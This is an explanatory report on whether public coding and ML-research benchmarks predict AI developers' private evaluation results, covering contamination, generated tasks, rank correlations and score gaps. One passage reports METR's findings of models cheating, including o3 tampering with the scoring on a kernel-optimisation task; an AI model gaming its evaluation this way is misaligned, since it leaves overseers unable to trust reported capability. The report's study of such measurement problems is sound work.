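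OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the original solution and 15 turns to try different ways of getting the other model to reproduce it. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini gave details of one fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

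This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could recall, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned may not use it when working on the code. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word.

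Popular machine-learning repositories carry the same risk, and cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from recalling what it has memorised. A better defence is to use changes merged after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Active projects supply plenty of these changes. vLLM alone merged 1,918 commits (recorded sets of edits) in June 2026, according to Deng and colleagues. InfraDev goes back to January 2025, so newer models may have seen some of its solutions.

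In OpenAI's cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is made from known vulnerabilities. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one from 2024. OpenAI therefore used the same defence, building a second set from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's cutoff.

Calibration requires every model to attempt the same tasks, so the changes must be newer than the latest training cutoff among the models. A set that is newer than Astra's cutoff may already be in the training data of its successor. Builders will have to keep adding tasks and run the older models on them too, which costs money.

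### MLOps-Bench and invented changes

Another way to avoid memorised solutions is to invent changes that nobody has made. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does this with 212 tasks generated from 31 public repositories. The tasks cover keeping machine-learning systems running, from preparing data and training models to serving predictions, monitoring results and controlling releases.

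Tran and colleagues first froze a copy of each repository and collected evidence about how it worked. Their generator, which used a model from Anthropic's Claude family, looked for a gap, such as a missing input check in a prediction service, and wrote a request to fill it. It then wrote a reference solution and a plausible but faulty one, which might handle normal inputs but overlook malformed ones. The tests were written after both solutions. Tran and colleagues accepted a task only if the reference solution passed every test and the faulty one failed for the intended reason.

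One task is to build an automated release process for a model that forecasts healthcare waiting times. Its requirements include at least 10,000 rows of data and model quality no more than 2% below a baseline, and the process must block unsafe releases.

Tran and colleagues used 25 tasks to develop the method and the other 187, from 29 repositories, to test agents. Codex with GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.2% of tasks and passing 68.7% of individual tests. Because 31.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 187, the researchers may have averaged several runs or left some tasks out. GPT-5.5 completed only 16.9% of tasks in a simpler harness.

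The 68.7% is inflated by tests of behaviour that the repositories already had. These make up 736 of the 1,299 tests in the evaluation set, so an agent that changed nothing should score about 57%. The 31.2% is the better figure to compare with Monorepo-Bench, because in both cases an attempt counts only if it passes every test.

Generated tasks have several advantages for calibration. Models have no past solution to memorise, at least until future models train on the published tasks. The builder can choose the mix of work. MLOps-Bench, for example, has about 30 tasks in each of seven categories, including monitoring and data preparation. Finding such work among existing pull requests is harder. When Tran and colleagues used a classifier to pick 25 operational tasks from SWE-bench, pairs of reviewers agreed that only 12 qualified. They accepted all 25 of the generated tasks they were shown.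 Writing the request and tests together also helps keep them consistent, and reviewers found that the tests covered the stated requirements in nine of ten tasks.

But no engineer needed these changes or spent time making them, so there is no record of how hard they were for a person. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that generated requests can be more explicit and more localised than real ones. Their instructions also narrow the range of sizes, because they call for reference solutions of two to six files and roughly 150 to 400 lines. The choice of repositories is another problem, because many predict things like loan approvals, diamond prices or staff turnover, and only two of the 31 involve generative AI. A model could be very good at this work and still struggle with the code that trains a large language model on thousands of chips.

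Using Claude to generate the tasks might favour Claude models, for instance if the requests match their style. GPT-5.5 ranked first, so any such advantage wasn't large enough to put a Claude model ahead of it, but it could still affect a comparison between companies.

Suppose a model completed 30% of the tasks in MLOps-Bench and 60% of OpenAI's pull requests. An outsider couldn't tell whether the gap came from the kind of work, the generated requests or the tests, because all three differ from OpenAI's. Fewer things would differ if the public tasks were past pull requests to vLLM. MLOps-Bench is therefore more useful as a supplement, covering work that pull requests miss, than as the main public set.

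### The public tasks in OpenAI's own suite

OpenAI runs three mostly public tests, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised, alongside the private ones in its suite. The public and private results therefore come from the same laboratory and largely the same models, but the work and the scoring are quite different.

In NanoGPT, if *t* is the time that the small language model takes to reach a target quality, the score is

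clamp((*t*_baseline − *t*_trial) / *t*_baseline, 0, 1).

The clamp sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a script that slows training gets the same score as one that changes nothing.

PostTrainBench Lite starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The five-hour limit is half that of the full PostTrainBench. The base models are two versions of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3, and the four benchmarks test competition mathematics, school mathematics, Python programming and the use of software functions. If *S* is the benchmark score, the agent receives

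clamp((*S*_trial − *S*_base) / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base), 0, 1),

where *S*_instruct is the score of a reference model that has been through instruction training. Suppose the base model scores 20% and the reference 70%. An agent that raises the base model to 45% gets 0.5. When the two fixed scores are close together, small random differences count for much more: with a base of 60% and a reference of 65%, an extra 2 points are worth 0.4. A language model also checks for cheating, such as training on the benchmark's own questions, and gives those runs a zero.

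For MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI kept the most informative competition problems from its 2024 version and replaced others with problems from 2025 and 2026, which should also reduce exposure to old solutions. For each problem, it first used a harness that spends extra computation to produce a reference set of strong solutions. The agent works without that harness, can see its test score up to three times, and receives a percentile rank:

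100 × (reference solutions it beats) / (all reference solutions),

leaving aside ties, whose treatment OpenAI doesn't specify. An agent that beats 30 out of 50 reference solutions would be at the 60th percentile. Outsiders could enter the same competitions, but they couldn't calculate the same percentile without OpenAI's reference solutions.

In all three tests, the agent can run an experiment, see whether a number improves and try again. An engineer reproducing a pull request, by contrast, has to fit new code into a large existing system and pass tests that give no feedback. NanoGPT scores might still rise with research-debugging scores, but only because newer models are better at most technical work. A conversion based on that pattern would fail for a model trained especially hard on one kind of task. OpenAI cautions that success on NanoGPT does not demonstrate the ability to design and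 run training at the scale of its largest models.

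## Checking whether models come out in the same order

At a minimum, outsiders need models that do better on a public task set to also tend to do better on the internal test. No published study appears to have checked this by correlating scores on public machine-learning repositories with a developer's scores on its own research work. The best evidence for now is in OpenAI's system cards, which report private tests alongside public benchmarks for some of the same models.

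### The pairs that OpenAI has published

Most of the pairs below come from four OpenAI documents: the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini; the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex; and the cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gives many scores only in charts, so for those the table shows which model scored higher according to the document's text.

| Models | Internal test | Public or outside test | Same order? |
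|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o4-mini | OpenAI PRs: 44%, 39% | PaperBench: 18%, 24% | No |
| o3, o4-mini | OpenAI PRs: 44%, 39% | METR time horizon: 90 minutes, 75 minutes | Yes |
| o3, o4-mini | OpenAI PRs: 44%, 39% | SWE-bench Verified: chart only | Missing |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI PRs: equal | PaperBench-10: Codex higher | Internal tie |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, comparison models | Monorepo-Bench: GPT-5.4 slightly higher | MLE-Bench: GPT-5.4 much higher | Yes |
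| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Research debugging: 78.05%, lower (chart only) | NanoGPT: Astra higher | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Research debugging: 78.05%, lower (chart only) | ReproBAIT: 83%, 69% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol | Research debugging: GPT-6 Sol slightly lower | InfraDev, Megatron-LM tasks: 10 of 19, 8 of 19 | No |

In PaperBench, agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and PaperBench-10 uses ten of those papers. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. ReproBAIT, which SecureBio ran for the Astra card, measures how closely agents can match the performance of published biological AI models when rebuilding those models from the papers.

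The clearest reversal is between o3 and o4-mini. The larger model, o3, reproduced more of OpenAI's pull requests, but o4-mini and the older o1, which scored 23%, did better at replicating papers on PaperBench. The two tests differ in grading as well as tasks. PaperBench splits the papers into 8,316 small steps and gives credit for each one, so an agent that gets halfway through every task would do well on it but fail every pull request.

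In the other reversal, GPT-6 Sol solved two more of InfraDev's Megatron-LM tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol when neither had extra hints, but scored slightly lower on OpenAI's research debugging test. Two tasks out of 19 could easily be luck, and each bug on the 41-bug debugging test is worth 2.4 points, so the models may differ there by only a bug or two. The two tests also cover different work, since only one InfraDev task is a bug fix.

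Reading the missing values off the charts requires care with the older models. OpenAI copied the OpenAI PRs scores for o1 and GPT-4o from earlier cards and says they are for reference only. It later fixed incorrect grading on a minority of the tasks, and estimates that the fix would raise the older scores by 1 to 5 points. On the SWE-bench Verified chart, models before o3-mini used a public harness called Agentless, while o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini used an internal one that OpenAI designed for editing and debugging files over many steps. Part of the newer models' lead over the older ones on that chart therefore comes from the change in harness.

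The GPT-5.5 card would be the best place to look for more pairs. OpenAI's contents list shows that the card's self-improvement section covers Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench, research debugging and OPQA, so OpenAI was already using research debugging before it introduced the GPT-5.6 suite. Scores for the same models on both Monorepo-Bench and research debugging would show whether the retired test and its replacement rank models in the same order.

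Combining scores from several cards can rank models in an order that no single test produced. OpenAI publishes the result for every scenario in Cyber Range, its private test of attacks on simulated networks. In December 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of 11 scenarios, or 81.8%. In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15, or 80%. A table of these percentages would put the older model first, but the March version had four extra scenarios. On the original 11, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. GPT-5.2 Thinking appears to have dropped from 63.6% to 47% between the same two cards, although it passed the same seven scenarios each time. OpenAI had no results for it on the four new scenarios, and the 47% is correct only if those scenarios are counted as failures.

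### Measuring rank agreement

The two usual measures of rank agreement are Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. Both equal 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

For Spearman's correlation, each model gets a rank from 1 to *n* on each test. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, provided there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

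Kendall's correlation uses pairs of models. If *C* is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Suppose the public test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and the internal test ranks them A, C, B, D, E. The ranks of B and C each differ by 1, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The tests put nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order and reverse one, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

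Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order, here 90%. Spearman's ρ gives more weight to large changes in rank. If E came first on the internal test and the other four models stayed in order, τ would be 0.2 and ρ would be 0.

With so few models, even strong agreement can arise by chance. Five models can come out in 120 different orders. If the internal and public orders were unrelated, the probability of a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be 2/120, or 0.017, which is the two-sided *p*-value for a perfect match. There are four ways to swap two neighbours, so the *p*-value when at most one pair of neighbours is swapped is 2 × (1 + 4)/120, or 0.083. With five models, only perfect agreement meets the usual 5% standard.

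| Number of models | Possible orders | *p*-value for perfect agreement | Most reversed pairs with *p* below 0.05 (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | Cannot reach 0.05 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | Cannot reach 0.05 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 1 of 15 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 5 of 28 |

The published pairs fall far short of this. For o3 and o4-mini, the correlation between OpenAI PRs and PaperBench is −1, and between OpenAI PRs and METR's time horizon it is +1. With only two models, the correlation has to be −1 or +1 unless there is a tie. Adding up the agreements and disagreements in the table of pairs wouldn't help either, because the rows come from different tests and several repeat the same models.

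Outsiders could do much better by running the public tasks themselves. OpenAI has scored at least eight models on research debugging: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) and the three GPT-6 models (Astra, Sol and Luna). If an outsider ran all eight on the same public tasks, the resulting order could differ from OpenAI's on five of the 28 pairs and still pass the 5% test. The outsider would need OpenAI's exact scores and would need to check that the debugging test hadn't changed between cards.

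GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking tied on OpenAI PRs, so that pair can't count for or against a public test. A version of Kendall's measure called τ-b adjusts for exact ties, but not for near ties such as 44% and 43%, which may be just as hard to tell apart. A sensible check is to calculate the correlation many times, adding random error of a realistic size to the scores each time, and report how much it varies.

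### Newer models usually score higher on everything

A low *p*-value is only evidence that the two orders are related, which hardly anyone doubted. AI companies try to make each flagship model better than the last at most technical work, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together. In every agreement in the table of pairs except METR's, a new flagship beats earlier models. The two reversals involve models that came out together or were close in ability.

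These invented scores for five successive releases show how little a perfect correlation can mean:

| Release | Public score | Internal score | Public gain | Internal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | | |
| 2 | 32% | 18% | 12 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 47% | 23% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 52% | 43% | 5 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 60% | 53% | 8 points | 10 points |

Both tests rank the models in order of release, so ρ and τ are 1. The release dates alone would have given the same order. But the two tests rank the gains from one model to the next in exactly opposite orders. An outsider watching the public scores for a sudden jump in research ability would have raised the alarm over the third model and been reassured by the fourth, which had the largest internal gain.

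Comparing gains is the simplest way to remove the trend, but it needs precise scores. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, each gain has a standard error of about 7. Neighbouring gains also share a score. If the third model's score is too high by chance, its gain will be too large and the fourth model's too small, so the *p*-values in the earlier table don't apply to gains.

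Another method is partial correlation, which estimates how closely the two tests agree after allowing for release order. If τ_PI is the correlation between the public and internal tests, and τ_PR and τ_IR are their correlations with release order, then Kendall's partial correlation is

(τ_PI − τ_PR τ_IR) / √((1 − τ_PR²)(1 − τ_IR²)).

In another example with five models, each test departs from release order by swapping one pair of neighbours. If both tests swap the same pair, τ_PI and the partial correlation are both 1. If they swap different pairs, τ_PI is 0.6, but the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.64)/0.36, or about −0.11. Only the departures from release order provide useful information, so if either test has none, the formula becomes 0/0.

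Comparing models of one generation rules out release date as the easy explanation for a matching order, but price replaces it, because nearly any test will put a flagship above a budget model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest.

The cyber results for the GPT-6 family illustrate this. Astra, Sol and Luna scored 100%, 81.7% and 43.4% on the public ExploitBench. On OpenAI's private set of newer vulnerabilities, their highest success rates were 31.5%, 5.5% and 0%. Both sets rank the models in the same order, which is also their order in OpenAI's product range. Comparing models of similar cost that were released close together, such as GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, is a harder test, though detecting small differences between them requires more tasks.

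### When a newer model does worse

Models that score lower than their predecessors are especially valuable for calibration, because a public test that reproduced the drops would give information that release dates alone could not. OpenAI has published several such results. In September 2026, it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, and both scored slightly lower on research debugging than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. On KernelGen 1P, which tests programming for OpenAI's own hardware, GPT-6 Sol scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, while the two Lunas performed similarly.

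Public tests can sometimes rank models in the same order as a developer's private tests, at least in cybersecurity. In the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored above GPT-5.2 Thinking but below the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex on the public CVE-Bench. OpenAI found the same order on its private Cyber Range, where GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 47%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 73.33% and GPT-5.3-Codex 80%. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the top two models differed by only one scenario on Cyber Range, and both tests measure cybersecurity rather than machine-learning research.

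The order of two models can also depend on how much computing each uses. On ExploitGym, another public cyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3% and GPT-6 Sol reached 22.1%. But GPT-5.6 Sol used substantially more tokens, and at comparable token counts GPT-6 Sol was ahead. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 79.1% and GPT-6 Sol's was 66.3%, but the two were about level at similar token counts.

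Time limits may explain why research debugging and InfraDev rank the two Sols differently. InfraDev stops a run after 2.5 hours, which could favour a model that works efficiently, while OpenAI's description of research debugging gives no limit. The reversal could also be chance. An outsider could test whether time limits affect the order by running both models on the public tasks with several limits. If the order changes with the limit, a single rank correlation would hide the most important result.

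Changes to the harness can have a similar effect. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to keep and retrieve earlier material when the model's input fills up; older models summarised it. If an outsider tests Astra with the new system and GPT-5.6 Sol with the old one, the comparison reflects differences in the harness as well as the model. A customer may want that comparison, but for calibration the outsider has to use the same harness for each model that OpenAI used internally.

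Cheating can also change the order. METR (2026) detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness, so if two tests score cheating differently, Sol could fall behind models that cheat less on one test but not the other. The effect also depends on the tasks. METR found cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts overall, but on one task, speeding up a kernel, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs. The way cheating is scored would therefore matter far more for a public set with many optimisation tasks than for one made of ordinary pull requests.

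### OpenAI's tests disagree with one another

Even a perfect public copy of one internal test would rank models differently from some of OpenAI's other tests. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex equalled GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI PRs and was on a par with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on OPQA, the private test of diagnosing research problems. On the public tests, it beat both models at replicating papers but did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in machine-learning competitions, so whether it improved on that older model depends on which kind of work matters.

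Three months later, GPT-5.4 Thinking led the comparison models on Monorepo-Bench, but GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest on OPQA, at 8.33%. A public test that ranked GPT-5.4 Thinking first would match the result on Monorepo-Bench but not on OPQA.

This sets a limit on how well any public test can do. Suppose two internal tests put three of ten pairs of models in opposite orders, which gives a τ of 0.4 between them. For each of those three pairs, a public ranking without ties has to disagree with one internal test or the other. It will therefore have at least three disagreements in total, and at best it will have one with the first test and two with the second, for τ values of 0.8 and 0.6. In general, the average of the two values can't be higher than

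(1 + τ_internal) / 2,

where τ_internal is the correlation between the two internal tests. Here the limit is 0.7. Adding more public tasks won't raise it, so outsiders have to decide which internal test they want to match.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, particularly on OPQA. If GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33% represents five successes in 60 attempts, then even a model with none in 60 would not be significantly worse at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test, which compares success rates in small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.057. The evidence is weaker than this *p*-value suggests, because three attempts at the same problem are not independent. On Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI describes GPT-5.4's lead as only slight. The models' real abilities may therefore be in the same order on both tests.

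The same doubt applies to o3's 5-point lead over o4-mini on OpenAI PRs. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of tasks, but suppose there were 100 and each model tried each one once. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed would help show which is better. If o3 solved ten that o4-mini failed, and o4-mini solved five that o3 failed, two equally good models would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 30% of the time. Even if o3 solved five that o4-mini failed, and o4-mini solved none that o3 failed, the *p*-value would still be 0.0625. Several attempts at each task could make the comparison more precise.

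OpenAI's published error ranges may not fully reflect this uncertainty. In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI calculates them by repeatedly drawing at random from a model's attempts at each problem. If a model failed all three attempts at a problem, every draw contains only failures, so that problem adds nothing to the error range. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can underestimate uncertainty on small tests, especially for problems with pass rates near 0 or 100%. The method also treats the set of problems as fixed, so two models could have error ranges that don't overlap and still swap places on a new set of similar problems.

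Other disagreements come from how models interact with the test. OpenAI suspects that o3-mini did badly on OpenAI PRs because it followed instructions poorly and was confused about the format for calling tools. A public harness that tolerated those mistakes could move o3-mini up the order even if its programming ability were the same. The order can also depend on which score is used. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, and OpenAI reports both the share of jobs that a model completes and the money those jobs originally paid. A version of o3 with web browsing and no training to refuse requests had the highest completion rate on the coding jobs, at 55%, but it earned $76,250, less than the $86,100 earned by the launch version without browsing.

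OpenAI could show how much of the disagreement is noise without revealing any of its tasks. It could split the 41 debugging problems into random halves many times and publish how often the halves put two models in the same order. If the halves often disagreed, outsiders would know not to expect much agreement from a public test either. If the halves agreed but debugging and KernelGen 1P did not, that disagreement would more likely reflect real differences in skill.

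### Comparing models from different developers

Internal tests can't show whether one company's model is better than another's unless both models take the same test. If OpenAI's best model solved 60% of OpenAI's private pull requests and Anthropic's best solved 70% of Anthropic's, Anthropic might have the better model, or its pull requests might be easier, its prompts clearer, or its hidden tests less strict.

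For the same reason, outsiders should not pool the scores when they calculate a rank correlation. In this invented example, each company has scored two models on its own internal test:

| Model | Public score | Score on its developer's internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Company X, older | 40% | 20% |
| Company X, newer | 60% | 40% |
| Company Y, older | 30% | 50% |
| Company Y, newer | 50% | 70% |

Within each company, the public test ranks the two models in the same order as the internal test, so τ is 1. If we pool the four internal scores as if they came from one test, three pairs agree and three disagree, so τ is 0. All three disagreements are between models from different companies, whose internal scores can't meaningfully be compared. Pooling can also make agreement look better than it is, for instance if the company with the stronger models has the easier test. Counting only pairs from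 the same developer and then combining the counts avoids both problems.

The obvious way to link two private tests is to run at least one model on both. A company could technically run a competitor's model on its tasks, but that would usually mean sending its private code to the competitor. OpenAI has taken precautions against a much smaller risk, running OpenAI PRs without web browsing because of concerns that its internal code might leak onto the internet.

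A public test can rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it can't show that the ranking would hold on either company's private work. Each model may be adapted to its own company's tools and coding style, so it might do best on its own company's work. The better research engineer would then be a different model at each company.

Private tests that belong to neither developer could help here. In OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says the model achieved state-of-the-art results on the firm's internal coding benchmarks. A customer like this can test models from every developer on code that none of them has seen. But OpenAI chose the quotation for its own announcement, and the quotation includes no scores. If several such firms published full rankings, outsiders could check whether tasks from public repositories predict how models rank on private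 code in general, though not on an AI developer's own code.

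## Measuring the gap in absolute scores and finding its causes

Nobody appears to have published the gap between a model's score on public repository tasks and its score on an AI developer's private test under the same conditions. Researchers have more evidence about what would cause such a gap, from comparisons of open-source code with startups' private code, short runs with long ones, and code that passes tests with code that a project's maintainers would accept.

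### Measuring the gap for one model

The gap is the public score minus the internal score. To measure it, an outsider takes a model that the developer has already scored and runs it on the public tasks under the developer's conditions. These include the exact model version, the harness, the reasoning setting, time and token limits, internet access, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled. If the developer hasn't disclosed one of these conditions, the outsider can run the public tasks with two plausible settings for it and report both gaps.

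The error range has to allow for uncertainty in both scores. If the model passes a share *p*_pub of *n*_pub public tasks and a share *p*_int of *n*_int internal ones, the standard error of the gap is

√(*p*_pub(1 − *p*_pub)/*n*_pub + *p*_int(1 − *p*_int)/*n*_int).

Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 public tasks and 78% of 41 internal bugs. The gap is −18 points with a standard error of 7.3, so the 95% range runs from about −32 to −4. With 10,000 public tasks, the range would still run from −31 to −5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 41 bugs.

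To look for the causes of the gap, the outsider can change one condition, run the same public tasks again and see how much the score changes. The combined effect of several changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects. A longer time limit might add 10 points when the requests are detailed but only 2 when they are vague, because an agent that has misunderstood a request gains little from extra time.

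### Unfamiliar private code

A model may have learned a public repository's layout and conventions from its training data, even if that data didn't include the solution to a particular task. With private code, it has to work these out during the run.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of public and private code. Its authors work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and are not the team behind InfraDev. The benchmark has 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories and a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that belonged to startups. Scale AI publishes the scores on the commercial set but not the code.

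| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 points |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points |

All of these models, which are now old, did worse on the commercial code, by about 6 points on average. The 95% range of the gap is about 5 to 16 points for GPT-5 at high reasoning. For Opus 4.1, the range just includes zero.

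The ranking also changes, with Opus 4.1 moving from third to first, ahead of both GPT-5 settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtaking Sonnet 4. These changes reverse three of the 15 pairs, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 14% of the time. The reversals could also be due to chance, since Opus 4.1 leads GPT-5 by only about six commercial tasks and Gemini leads Sonnet 4 by about three.

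Unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for the lower scores. The startups' tasks may also be harder. Scores differ widely even within the public set, where every model scored below 10% on some repositories and some models exceeded 50% on others. Because the comparison covers only 11 public and 18 commercial repositories, a different selection could have produced quite a different gap, so the error ranges above are probably too narrow.

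Scale AI has a third set of 858 unpublished tasks, from 12 more open-source repositories, that could help separate the explanations. If a model did worse on these than on the published tasks, it may have learned the published ones. If it did equally well on both open-source sets and worse only on the commercial one, something about the commercial code would more likely be the cause.

Familiarity with the code could give models a larger advantage on machine-learning repositories than it does in this comparison. Deng, Da and colleagues chose public repositories with copyleft licences, which put legal conditions on reuse, because they expected AI companies to leave such code out of their training data. PyTorch and vLLM have permissive licences, so models have probably seen more of their code.

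The evidence is still indirect, because business software from a startup differs from the research code of an AI developer. A developer could also train a model on its own repository or adapt it to its internal tools. The model's familiarity with the private code would then raise the internal score instead of the public one.

### Limits on time, money and computing

The gaps in the table are based on the assumption that Scale AI used the same limits for both sets. The public runs stopped after 50 turns or $2, but Deng, Da and colleagues don't specify a cost limit for the commercial runs. They probably used the same limit, because all six rows of commercial results have counterparts in the capped public results.

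They also report higher public scores, 41.8% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 42.7% for Sonnet 4, without mentioning the $2 limit. If the commercial runs had the same settings as these, the gaps would be 26 points for GPT-5 and 34 for Sonnet 4, instead of 10 and 9. An outsider who didn't know about the limits could therefore blame private code for a gap that came mostly from the budget.

Both sets of public scores come from the same tasks and the same harness, SWE-Agent. From one set to the other, Sonnet 4 gained 25 points and GPT-5 gained 16, which put Sonnet 4 slightly ahead of GPT-5. Higher spending was probably the main reason for the gains, although other settings may have changed too.

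The amount of detail in the request can have an equally large effect, as it did in InfraDev. Scale AI's staff had added to each task a list of requirements and the names of any functions that the tests would call. When the agents received only the problem description, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Scores on a public set would therefore be too low if its requests were vaguer than OpenAI's, and too high if they were more detailed.

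In open-ended tests, where an agent keeps trying to improve a result, the length of the run matters even more. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time or the fewest training steps. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs by 18 models on the version that counts steps. Each run had eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted about eight days. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's version uses one H100 for less than a day. The longest public runs therefore used over 60 times as much GPU time, on better chips.

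Prime Intellect's agents started from a script that took 3,290 steps to reach the target quality, while the human record was 2,600 steps. The percentages below show how much of that 690-step gap each model closed.

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 steps (41%) | 2,726 steps (82%) | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 steps (36%) | 2,920 steps (54%) | 2.9 |
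| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 steps (24%) | 2,930 steps (52%) | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 steps (19%) | 3,042 steps (36%) | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 steps (28%) | 3,058 steps (34%) | 3.4 |

Fable 5 closed twice as much of the difference in its full run as in the first day. The models' ranking also depends on when the runs stop. After 24 hours, Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 and the ordinary Sol, but both finished with better results than Sol Pro. Sol, however, had nearly twice as much time as Sol Pro.

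These figures are higher than a typical single attempt would produce, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising. It warns that results vary a lot from run to run. Results also varied with the harness. Kimi K3 closed 46% of the difference in its developer's harness and 52% in Prime Intellect's.

The scoring formula alone can create a large gap. Fable 5 saved 564 steps, which is 82% of the distance to the human record but only 17% of the baseline step count. OpenAI divides the saving by the baseline, so the score on its scale would be 0.17. That score still isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measures time, and a method that needs fewer steps may make each step slower.

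The starting point matters for a similar reason. Over 82 recorded improvements, volunteers had cut the time for the speedrun from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR started six models from the 78th record. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. In OpenAI's version, models start much further from the limit, since the best human solution saves 72% of the baseline time. The same model could therefore score low in METR's set-up and high in OpenAI's.

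### What counts as success

Hidden tests check only whether a change works, while a maintainer also looks at its documentation, its own tests and how easy it will be to maintain.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 measured the difference on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

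Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one usable, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. With a sample of only four, the true share of usable changes could be as high as 60%. Both projects also have high standards, and an internal research script may not need full documentation.

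METR (2026) published a larger study in March, in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The unadjusted difference was 35 points.

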